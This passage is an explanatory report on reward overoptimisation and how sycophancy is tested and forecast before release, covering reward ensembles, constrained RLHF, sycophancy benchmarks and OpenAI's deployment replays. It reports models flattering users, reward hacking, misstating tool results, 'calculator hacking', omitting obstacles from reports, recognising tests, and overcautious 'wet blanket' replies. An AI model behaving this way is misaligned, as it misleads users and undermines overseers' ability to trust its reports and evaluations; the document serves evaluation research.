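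Reward ensembles address errors that vary from one reward model to another. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then optimised for either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-$n$ sampling, these methods removed overoptimisation even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, they also needed a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

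An ensemble of reward models cannot correct a mistake that all its members share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used preferences from human annotators and found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. Assistants trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats, because every reward model scored them highly. The problem is acute for hearts, because five predictors trained on Meta's data would all give high scores to a warm goodbye, correctly predicting that users reward it.

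The remaining option is to replace the weighted sum with a floor. Han and colleagues suggest this themselves: pursue hearts only on condition that the helpfulness score stays high. In symbols, the engineers maximise $\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{approval}}]$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{helpful}}]\geq\theta$. The usual method solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\mu\geq0}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_{\text{approval}}]+\mu\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_{\text{helpful}}]-\theta\right)$$

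Here $\mu$ is a weight on helpfulness that the algorithm raises during training while helpfulness is below the floor $\theta$ and lowers once helpfulness is above it. On Meta's figures, the moderate version would have met a floor of 1.40 but the aggressive one would not, and neither would have met a floor of 1.50.

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023). It found the level at which further increases in each reward began to lower quality, and used those levels as training targets. The best method kept the model as close as possible to its starting point while hitting each target. It outperformed fixed weights on the rewards and was more stable when training ran three times as long. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results. The evidence is modest because the experiment used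 GPT-2 and only two rewards, and measured quality as an average of other automatic text metrics. It is also more direct evidence for capping each reward than for setting a minimum level of helpfulness.

Newer work tests floors directly. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximises a safety score subject to a minimum helpfulness score. The trained model improved on safety and met the helpfulness floor on test data, though both scores came from learned reward models. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses a practical flaw in the older algorithms, whose guarantees cover the average of all the models produced during training, even though a company releases the last one.

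A floor is the best of these remedies for approval signals because it sets the minimum helpfulness the company will accept, but it works only if the helpfulness score is accurate. Meta's helpfulness and heart rewards also used different sets of prompts, and a floor measured on reasoning questions would miss damage to conversations about relationships. A sensible design would measure helpfulness on the same kinds of conversation that supply the hearts, keep the approval weight low, and add a small KL penalty. Even then, someone has to check that the helpfulness score still tracks audited quality.

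### Monitoring a training run

To run the check, engineers plot the proxy score against audited quality during training. They save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals. Wolf and colleagues evaluated theirs every 300 steps in runs of 6,000. Each checkpoint answers the same set of prompts, none of which appear in training. The reward model gives the proxy score, and graders who cannot see that score compare each reply with the starting model's. The graders may also be wrong, so they need a separate check.

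The proxy score makes a better horizontal axis than KL for plotting quality. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Overoptimisation begins where the quality curve flattens or turns down.

An average can hide the point at which quality starts to fall. Suppose that companionship chats make up 30% of traffic and improve by 6 points, while technical help makes up 20% and gets worse by 8. If other uses stay the same, overall quality rises by 0.2 points and the plot looks flat. The team should draw a separate curve for each type of use, although this can still miss harm confined to a few users. Similarly, Wolf and colleagues found that the average proxy and gold scores drew closer over successive rounds, while their full distributions still diverged at high KL. Reading the replies with the highest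 proxy scores is an easy way to look for this divergence.

Counting telltale phrases takes even less work. In 10,000 replies, Meta's baseline would produce about 72 containing "bye" and the moderate version about 200, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Users would give the same replies only about ten hearts. The telltale phrases vary with the reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), for example, describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies.

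The hard part is knowing which phrases to count. OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the habit crept in without any evaluation score collapsing. According to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026), the company found it after a safety researcher asked for the two words to be included in an analysis of ChatGPT's verbal habits. Mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175%. The source was a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its responses therefore averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions as other responses. Splitting the counts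 by type of use would expose this difference at once.

Nobody would have put "goblin" on a list of words to watch, so it is better to compare the frequency of every word and short phrase at each checkpoint with its frequency in the starting model, and have a person review the largest increases. A script that does this can also count behaviours such as closing questions. It will miss flattery that takes a different form each time, so the quality audit is still needed.

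The team should also write down its stopping rule before the run begins. With illustrative numbers, it might be:

- Every 500 steps, graders compare 600 replies from the checkpoint with replies from the starting model.
- Training stops if the checkpoint's win rate is more than 4 points below its earlier peak at two audits in a row.
- Training pauses for investigation if any phrase has more than doubled in frequency and appears in over 1% of replies.

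The margin of error on 600 comparisons is about 4 points, which is why the rule requires two bad audits. For a type of use with only 100 of the prompts, the margin is about 10 points, so important types of use need more prompts.

Meta's moderate version shows why it matters when a team writes its launch rule. The model's use of "bye" nearly tripled, which would have triggered the pause, but its helpfulness score fell by an amount that many teams would accept. A team that saw these results first could write a reasonable rule to justify either pausing or launching, and the 9.7% rise in hearts would make launching more attractive.

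When the rule stops a run, the team should go back to the checkpoint with the best audited quality. Continuing to train with a corrected reward is riskier, because Wolf and colleagues found that overoptimised models were hard to recover. The chosen checkpoint then needs a fresh audit on new prompts, because the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck.

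## How is sycophancy tested before release?

A checkpoint that does well in quality audits still needs a test specifically for sycophancy, which OpenAI lacked in April 2025. Such tests are hard to write because agreeing with a user is often right. Testers need situations in which the pleasing reply and the useful reply differ, and a way to tell which one the model gave. Test designs range from pairs of one-line questions to conversations lasting dozens of turns, and a model can do well on some while failing others.

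### Short tests

The cheapest design asks the same question twice, with the user leaning in opposite directions. In one version the user writes, "I think our town should close the high street to cars. Would the shops suffer?" In the other, the user thinks that closing it is a terrible idea. The evidence about shops is the same, so the verdict should be too. A grader, usually a language model, records whether each reply favours or opposes the closure. With $N$ pairs, the score is

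$$S=\frac{n_{\text{with}}-n_{\text{against}}}{N}$$

where $n_{\text{with}}$ counts the pairs in which the model sided with the user both times, and $n_{\text{against}}$ the pairs in which it opposed the user both times. Subtracting $n_{\text{against}}$ cancels out random wavering, which should go against the user as often as with them. If the model sides with the user in 50 of 200 pairs and against the user in 10, $S$ is 0.20.

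This design works even on questions that nobody can settle, because it tests consistency rather than correctness. A model can therefore get a perfect score of 0 by giving the same wrong answer to both versions, or by answering everything with "there are good arguments on both sides". The two versions must contain the same facts, because a new fact can justify a different answer. If only one version mentions that the user owns a shop that depends on roadside parking, the answers should differ, and the test would wrongly count that difference as sycophancy.

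Pushback tests measure the share of a model's correct first answers that it abandons when the user disputes them. In the lunch business example from earlier, the assistant correctly works out that the business must sell 112 lunches a day to break even, and the user replies, "That's wrong, my accountant says 80." The stronger of two models will answer more of the difficult questions correctly at first, and may then be easier to talk out of those answers, which can skew the comparison. Testers can avoid this by using only the questions that both models got right. But these tests only work for questions with an answer key, whereas the complaints of April 2025 were largely about praise. The tests also give a perfect score to a model that never changes its answer.

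Feedback tests present the same work but change who the user says wrote it. The tester might submit a cover letter that names the wrong company and claims two more years of experience than the attached CV shows. In half the trials the user says "I wrote this", and in the other half "an applicant sent me this". If the model points out both faults in 90% of the applicants' letters and 60% of the users' own, the gap is 30 percentage points. Scoring whether the model points out the faults works better than scoring its tone, since gentler wording for the author is only good manners. Testers should also check the two rates separately, because a model that praises everyone's bad letters equally has no gap.

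Requests for personal advice rarely come with an answer key or planted faults. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, that instead draws on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was to blame. One part uses posts by people the voters judged to be in the wrong. For example, someone might ask whether it was fair to skip a sister's wedding because of the seating plan. The benchmark measures how often a model protects the user's self-image, for instance by reassuring them or avoiding direct criticism, and compares this with human replies. Across 11 models, the rate was 45 percentage points higher than for humans, both on these posts and on general requests for advice. When the researchers presented a conflict from each side in turn, the models sided with the user both times in 48% of cases.

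The 45-point gap shouldn't be read as an error rate, because the forum's votes reflect the norms of one online community, judging from one person's account. Strangers there are blunt, and a good friend would also offer more comfort than they do. The 48% figure is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on knowing the correct verdict: both parties to a quarrel can't be right on the same facts. As in the other short tests, though, the user sends only one message and doesn't come back the next day with more of the story.

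### Long conversations with a simulated user

Anthropic has published results showing how much single-message tests can miss. The results cover conversations about suicide and self-harm rather than flattery, but they compare three kinds of test on the same models. The figures below are percentages of appropriate responses.

| Model | Single message, clear risk | Conversation of several turns | Continuing a real conversation |
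|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The scenarios differ from column to column, so the drop from 97.2% to 56% doesn't measure the effect of length alone. Comparisons within a column are safer. On single messages, the older Opus model scores less than two points below its successor, and a release team could reasonably treat them as equal, but in the longer tests the gap is 30 points or more.

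Real users can't take part in thousands of long conversations for every candidate model, so testers have a second language model play the user. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, adapted one such benchmark, SpiralBench, to test two versions of ChatGPT. They wrote 14 opening messages about conspiracy theories, manic or psychotic beliefs, and home-made physics. Kimi K2, an open model, played a user with a "seeker" personality for 20 turns. Graders checked each ChatGPT reply for four harmful behaviours (sycophancy, escalation, reinforcing a delusion, harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushback, calming things down, changing the subject, suggesting outside help), and rated the strength of any they found from 1 to 3. The score is the total strength per turn, so a reply rated 2 for lavishing praise on the user and 3 for treating a delusion as fact adds 5 to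 the harmful total.

In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, but GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. Kirgis and colleagues calculated their margins of error from the variation between conversations, not between turns. This avoids the flaw in Meta's significance test, but each version's score depends on only 14 conversations.

The same researchers repeated the test through OpenAI's API, the connection developers use and most automated tests rely on. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly there as in the app, and the app version suggested outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5, the app version was slightly worse. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model two months apart, its behaviour reversed completely. Outsiders can do little about this, but a company can test the exact combination of model, system prompt and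 filters it plans to release.

Pre-release testing should also cover the model without its system prompt. Anthropic runs its suicide and self-harm evaluations this way to see the model's underlying tendencies. In the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the document describing its tests of those models, Anthropic reports some regressions in such conversations, which it largely dealt with by updating the system prompt of its own app. Seeing both the regressions and the effect of the update requires testing the model with and without that prompt.

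Anthropic's version of the simulated-user test can cover a wider range of situations. One Claude model, the auditor, acts out a scenario over dozens of exchanges with the model under test. Another model grades the transcript, and people check some of the grades. On this test, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 for both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. Anthropic has open-sourced a version of the tool, called Petri, and found in November 2025 that its 4.5 models were less sycophantic on it than any other leading model. Anthropic was testing its own products, and its charts show relative scores, not the share of replies that were flattering. But anyone can repeat the Petri comparison with a different auditor and judge, which isn't possible for most published safety scores.

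All these tests use simulated users, who may be more dramatic than real people or give up sooner, and a capable model may recognise the simulation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that suspicions of being tested appear significantly more often in its output than in that of earlier models. Averaging over a conversation can also hide when a behaviour occurred. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often in the app, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn, before most of the spiral.

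### Prefilling a conversation that has gone wrong

Prefilling uses a real conversation instead of an imitated one. Testers give the new model a transcript of a user's chat with an older model, as if the new model had written the assistant's side. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader decides whether it changed course. Suppose the older model spent six turns admiring the lunch business, and the founder now asks for help with a resignation letter. A good reply would first point out that the plan loses money. Changing course is difficult because language models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said. Anthropic compares it to steering a ship that is already moving. The same situation arises when a company upgrades its model and users continue old chats.

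A prefilled test measures whether a new model can recover after an older model has responded badly earlier in the conversation. It can't show how often the new model would have gone wrong by itself. The conversations also aren't typical. Anthropic, for example, took its self-harm examples from chats that users had shared through the feedback button, which few people press. Replaying a sample of ordinary traffic, which the next section covers, is a better way to estimate how often a model goes wrong.

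Anthropic's models did surprisingly poorly on its prefilled sycophancy test. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Yet Opus 4.5 had done very well on sycophancy with a simulated user, and it recovered in 91% of the prefilled self-harm conversations. A tendency to stay consistent with earlier replies can't fully explain the poor sycophancy results, because it would have affected both prefilled tests.

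The scores may partly reflect the choice of conversations. For this test, Anthropic used a broad set of older chats without selecting the ones in which Claude had behaved badly. If only 40% of them contained any flattery to correct, a perfect model would score 40%, and Haiku's 37% would be excellent. If 90% did, all three models failed badly. A grader could resolve this by first marking whether each transcript needed a correction, then scoring the two groups separately. Anthropic explains the results by saying that warmth and sycophancy trade off against each other, and that it had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more and Opus 4.5 less. That explanation fits the order of the three scores but does little to show how bad any of them is.

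### GPT-5's scores on hard prompts and in live traffic

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and that August it published results in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad response. Lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, its fast successor gpt-5-main scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning model gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040. The card's main sentence on the first two scores lists them in an order that seems to give GPT-5 the worse one, but its table is clear.

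OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paying ones. These figures answer a different question from the offline scores. A score on hard prompts describes how a model copes when flattery is tempting, while a rate in ordinary use also depends on how often people create such temptations. If a share $q_k$ of real messages is of type $k$, and the model flatters in a fraction $f_k$ of its replies to them, the rate in ordinary use is

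$$r=\sum_k q_k f_k$$

A hard test concentrates on the types with a high $f_k$ and ignores $q_k$. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of users ask for an opinion on their own work. The old model flatters 30% of them and 1% of everyone else, for an overall rate of 2.45%. The new model flatters only 10% of the people who share their work, but it now opens some other replies with a compliment and so flatters 3% of everyone else. Its score on the hard test is a third of the old model's, but its overall rate is higher, at 3.35%.

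GPT-5's offline sycophancy score fell by 64%, close to the 69% drop in live traffic, so the improvement was not confined to a few test prompts. OpenAI did not report the starting live rate, so the drop could have been from 10% of replies to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. The offline score of 0.145 doesn't show the live rate, because the test prompts were chosen to be difficult and the score reflects how sycophantic the replies are, not necessarily what share of them are sycophantic.

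OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, and it does not say in the card whether the same grader produced the published results. If it did, both the offline and live figures could look better than they should. The human graders employed by Kirgis and colleagues provide a useful check because GPT-5 was never trained to please them. Their scores also show a large improvement over GPT-4o, although they cover a mixture of harmful behaviours and come from much stranger conversations than most people have.

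### From flattery to emotional reliance

OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5 system card that emotional dependence on ChatGPT was important but hard to measure, partly because it seemed to be rare. By October it had two new tests, described in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). One checks that the model doesn't encourage unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, and the other covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. ChatGPT's default model of 15 August replied acceptably in 50.7% of the emotional-reliance cases and 27.3% of the mental-health cases. The 3 October version did so in 97.6% and 92.6%, respectively.

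Those results amount to 95% and 90% fewer failures. But OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. A model will score poorly on a test built from its own mistakes, which leaves its successor plenty of room to improve. For the October update as a whole, OpenAI reports a smaller reduction of 65–80% in replies that fell short of what it wanted.

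OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports tests of mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which simulated users try to draw out a bad reply. OpenAI uses these tests partly because older ones had reached their ceiling. A test on which the model already scores 97.6% can't show much further progress. The simulated users now respond to what the model writes, and graders check every reply instead of just the last. The score is the percentage of replies that comply with OpenAI's policies, which can make rare failures look trivial. If conversations have 20 replies each, and one conversation in ten contains a single dangerous reply, the model scores 99.5%. The share of conversations with at least one failure would be more informative.

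None of these tests would have caught the praise for the excrement-on-a-stick business, because the policies don't count praising a terrible investment as encouraging dependence or delusion. The tests cover the most serious harm an over-agreeable assistant can do, but not the much more common kind.

### What the newest system cards report

OpenAI's recent system cards cover agents that exceed their instructions at length but contain very little about flattery. The September *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no section on sycophancy in its chapters on model safety, health, hallucinations or alignment. It includes the simulated-user tests, on which Astra improved over GPT-5.6 Sol, and an emotional-reliance test for users under 18. The October documents, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), follow the same pattern in their safety and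 health chapters.

Both also list a newer benchmark, which OpenAI presents in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it, and it covers emergencies and also everyday problems such as stress and difficult relationships. That brings it closer to the situations in ELEPHANT, where a user may need to hear that they are part of the problem.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the seven safety highlights that open the November card for GPT-6.2, and none is about sycophancy. The closest is that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which is also a way of telling people what they want to hear. The highlights are not the full results, and OpenAI may well run sycophancy tests that it doesn't publish. Still, it no longer highlights the sycophancy measure it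 introduced after its best-known failure, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the gains of 2025 have lasted.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 lists sycophancy among the subjects of the alignment assessment. In the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic reports that the model is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6.

Google publishes less. The changes reported in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) concern safety, tone and unjustified refusals, and a model could do well on all three while agreeing with everything a user says. The card for the newer Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists as updated on 13 October 2026, is also relevant to any comparison of the companies. Outside researchers have taken up some of the work. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audits sycophancy in Gemini models over time.

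The largest independent testing effort covers mental health. In August 2026 Transluce, an AI evaluation organisation, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut cases, such as role-play about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how real users talk to their assistants, which made the simulated users more realistic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how their APIs differ from their consumer apps. Sycophancy tests need both this kind of information and this kind of access, and companies lose little by providing them.

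### When a model disagrees too much

A team that trains against these tests can overcorrect. In testing, Anthropic found that Haiku 4.5's extra pushback could sometimes feel excessive to the user. Sonnet 5 shows a milder version of this problem, giving slightly more "wet blanket" responses (Anthropic's term for excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising replies) as its sycophancy fell.

Companies have long counted unnecessary refusals, but that count doesn't detect a discouraging model, which answers the question in a way that makes the user regret asking. The Claude 4.5 models refused at most 0.075% of harmless requests on topics such as suicide prevention research, yet Haiku could still be tiresome to talk to. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra also check for excessive or needlessly judgmental caveats, which Astra adds less often than its predecessors.

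The remedy, as with the sound business plans earlier, is to include cases in which the user is right. Let $a$ be the rate at which a model agrees with users who are right, and $b$ the rate at which it agrees with users who are wrong. Three invented models might look like this:

| Model | Agrees when the user is right ($a$) | Agrees when the user is wrong ($b$) | $a-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatterer | 98% | 60% | 38 points |
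| Contrarian | 55% | 5% | 50 points |
| Discerning | 93% | 12% | 81 points |

An ordinary sycophancy test measures only $b$, the rate at which a model agrees with bad ideas, so it would rank a contrarian model first. Subtracting $b$ from $a$, the rate at which the model agrees with good ideas, measures how well it tells good ideas from bad ones. A model that agreed at random would score 0 on $a-b$, however often it agreed.

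Most of the test designs can include cases where the model should agree with the user as well as cases where it shouldn't. In a pushback test, testers can prefill wrong first answers half the time, so that the model should change its answer when the user corrects it. Feedback tests can include excellent cover letters, and the Reddit forum has plenty of posts by people who did nothing wrong. Simulated users are harder to balance, because a model that has learned to be wary of delusions may treat any unusual story as one. A good suite would include a user who believes that their employer is hiding a chemical leak and has the laboratory reports to prove it.

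A guardrail should set separate limits on $a$, the rate at which the model agrees with users who are right, and $b$, the rate at which it agrees with users who are wrong, instead of one limit on the difference. If an update took the discerning model from 93% and 12% to 83% and 2%, $a-b$ would stay at 81 points. The model would score better on a conventional sycophancy test, but it would disagree with another one in ten of the users who are right.

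## How can a new model be audited on real conversations before release?

A sycophancy test shows how a model responds to messages that testers wrote or picked. To estimate how often the model will flatter people in ordinary use, a company needs messages from real conversations, and it already has millions that users sent to the model it is about to replace. OpenAI has a method for reusing these messages, called Deployment Simulation, and published a detailed evaluation of it in June 2026.

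### How a replay works

Suppose that GPT-5.2 is the current model and OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* sets out five steps:

1. A program picks user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, stripped of identifying details. It keeps the conversation up to each chosen message and deletes everything after it, including GPT-5.2's reply.
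2. GPT-5.4 writes a new reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers fix the instructions that an automatic judge will follow for each known fault. The judge labels the new replies, and the share with the fault becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same judge labels a sample of GPT-5.4's live conversations, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

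In symbols, $r(X\to Y)$ is the rate of a fault when model $X$ answers messages from model $Y$'s conversations, and $r(X)$ is the rate when $X$ is live. OpenAI uses $r(5.4\to5.2)$ to forecast $r(5.4)$.

OpenAI chooses the messages at random, so the replays contain roughly the same mix of requests as the traffic they came from. If one message in 5,000 asks for an opinion on a business plan, about one replay in 5,000 will too. But OpenAI uses only conversations from people who let it improve its models with their data, and it excludes temporary chats, Enterprise accounts and conversations with file attachments. The missing attachments are the most serious gap for a sycophancy audit, because people who want an opinion on a novel or financial statements often upload them.

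### How accurate were the forecasts?

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 faults for each of three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although they made the first two sets of forecasts retrospectively. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

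The errors varied a great deal from fault to fault. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
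| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replays predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and it did. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. This was 21 times as common as predicted.

OpenAI also compared the replays with its "challenging prompts", difficult cases from real traffic where earlier models had misbehaved. In 13 cases, all involving disallowed content, a fault's live rate changed by at least 1.5 times. The replays predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Nine of the 13 cases were retrospective. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, on which every model had a perfect score, so the test predicted no change. Without those three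 cases, the replays were right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7.

A forecast that needs no replays, and simply assumes each fault will be as common in the new model as in the last one, did surprisingly well. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate on 11 of the 20 faults but no better on average. Among the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays were more accurate on 8. This comparison favours them, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on faults that changed a lot, and nobody knows before release which faults those will be. The main reason to run replays is that they can warn of a sudden rise, such as the one in lying about tools, which can't be predicted from the old model's rates.

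### Why register a forecast?

A model can score 97% on a set of hard prompts and then misbehave in live use without contradicting the test, because the score doesn't predict how often the model will misbehave there. A forecast of 10.6 cases per 100,000 can be checked against the rate in live use, so publishing forecasts in advance lets outsiders assess the audit as well as the model.

Registration also limits the choices a company can make after seeing the results. OpenAI fixed its list of faults, its scoring rule and a measurement window running from 7 to 21 days after release. If the judge finds a fault in $K$ of $N$ live replies, a forecast $p$ receives the penalty

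$$-\left[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\right]$$

This is the penalty Meta used to train its heart predictor, summed over all the replies. It gives common faults much more influence than rare ones. The replays scored worse than the previous model's rates, and their error on fabricated facts added more to their penalty than the whole gap between the two scores. Their threefold error on emotional reliance added only about a twentieth of that gap. A team worried about a rare fault should therefore check the forecast for that fault separately.

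OpenAI registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The main analysis uses the April forecasts, so its forecasts were made without knowledge of the live results, but not all were made before launch.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a mistake that had made the hard-prompt baseline look worse than it was. The $p$-value for the replays' advantage over hard prompts was 0.13 with the March forecasts, 0.006 with the April ones and 0.047 after the correction. OpenAI reports all three and says that the last should not count as confirmation. If it had registered nothing, readers could not have known how much the result depended on these changes.

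A company can check its forecasts only if it measures live traffic the same way after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the company couldn't fairly validate its published GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much. OpenAI had forecast that 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would violate its harassment policy. Its figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6, yet it found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated the two models side by side. Most of the apparent improvement must therefore come from changes in measurement. The simplest solution is to keep a copy of the old procedure and run it once more after release.

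The forecast and live rate can match perfectly and both be wrong. The same judge labels both samples, so any kind of flattery it fails to detect will be left out of both rates. People need to correct its labels separately.

### Where the errors come from

A replay can go wrong because the simulated conditions differ from the live product, or because people ask the new model different things. Once GPT-5.4 is live, researchers can measure the two effects separately:

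- Comparing $r(5.4\to5.4)$ with $r(5.4)$ measures simulation fidelity, because the model and the conversations are the same and only the conditions differ.
- Comparing $r(5.4\to5.2)$ with $r(5.4\to5.4)$ measures the effect of the conversations, because the model and the simulated conditions are the same.

Poor fidelity caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. With perfect fidelity, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect fidelity was poor mainly because they generated replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. OpenAI reports that the median fidelity error had fallen to a factor of 1.2 by July 2026. That figure excludes the effect of changes in what people ask, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier median of 1.5.

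OpenAI now reduces the remaining bias by also simulating the old model and comparing the two simulations. If the simulation misses half the cases for both models, both rates will be too low, but the ratio between them will still be right. The comparison doesn't help when the bias affects one model more than the other.

The mix of conversations changes with the seasons, the news and new features. The rate of a fault often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. The researchers sampled from a long period to get broad coverage and now think the most recent conversations would have been better.

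Coding agents are harder to simulate because they edit files and send requests over the internet, and letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the damage that the audit is meant to prevent. OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. The researchers gave this simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They then asked a judge to pick the real session from a pair. The judge chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart, and up from 11.6% without the extra material.

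### Can a model tell that it is in a replay?

A model that recognises a sycophancy test can be candid during the test and flatter people afterwards. To see how easily replays can be recognised as tests, the researchers gave transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each of six groups of conventional tests.

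The conventional tests were recognizable as tests mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In a replay, a real person wrote the user's side of the conversation. When GPT-5.2 mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out ChatGPT's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

This comparison was easier than a real audit because GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies in its own replays. A candidate model has to continue from an older model's replies, and might detect that they don't sound like its own. Newer models also show more signs of suspecting a test. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions.

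OpenAI puts more weight on a head-to-head comparison, in which a judge mistook Astra's replay for the real session 42.6% of the time. It also found that Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and about 57% fewer when it excluded tasks in which either model had voiced suspicion. Voiced suspicion therefore doesn't explain Astra's better behaviour, but a model may have suspicions that it doesn't write down. Coding replays also offer more clues than chat replays do, because the tool responses are artificial.

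### Using replays to look for flattery

Replays are useful for auditing models trained on approval because they use real people's questions but ignore whether those people liked the answers. A user who enjoys flattery makes a flattering model look better in an A/B test, but supplies only the question in a replay.

However, OpenAI's published evaluation provides little evidence of how well replays predict sycophancy, which was not among the 20 faults. The closest were encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs. For both, the forecast was slightly below GPT-5.2's live rate, but the live rate then rose, by about 2.5 times for emotional reliance. Two rare faults in one release are limited evidence, but they give no reason to assume that the method's average accuracy would apply to sycophancy.

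OpenAI says the method can estimate any property of a model in live use, so a team could measure sycophancy by writing instructions for another judge. Ordinary flattery is probably common enough to measure with a modest sample. If it appears in 1% of replies, 10,000 replays would give a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points.

Undeserved praise is harder to identify, because real conversations have no planted faults or answer key. One solution is to run the authorship test from the previous section on real messages in which users share their own work, changing only the words that say who wrote it.

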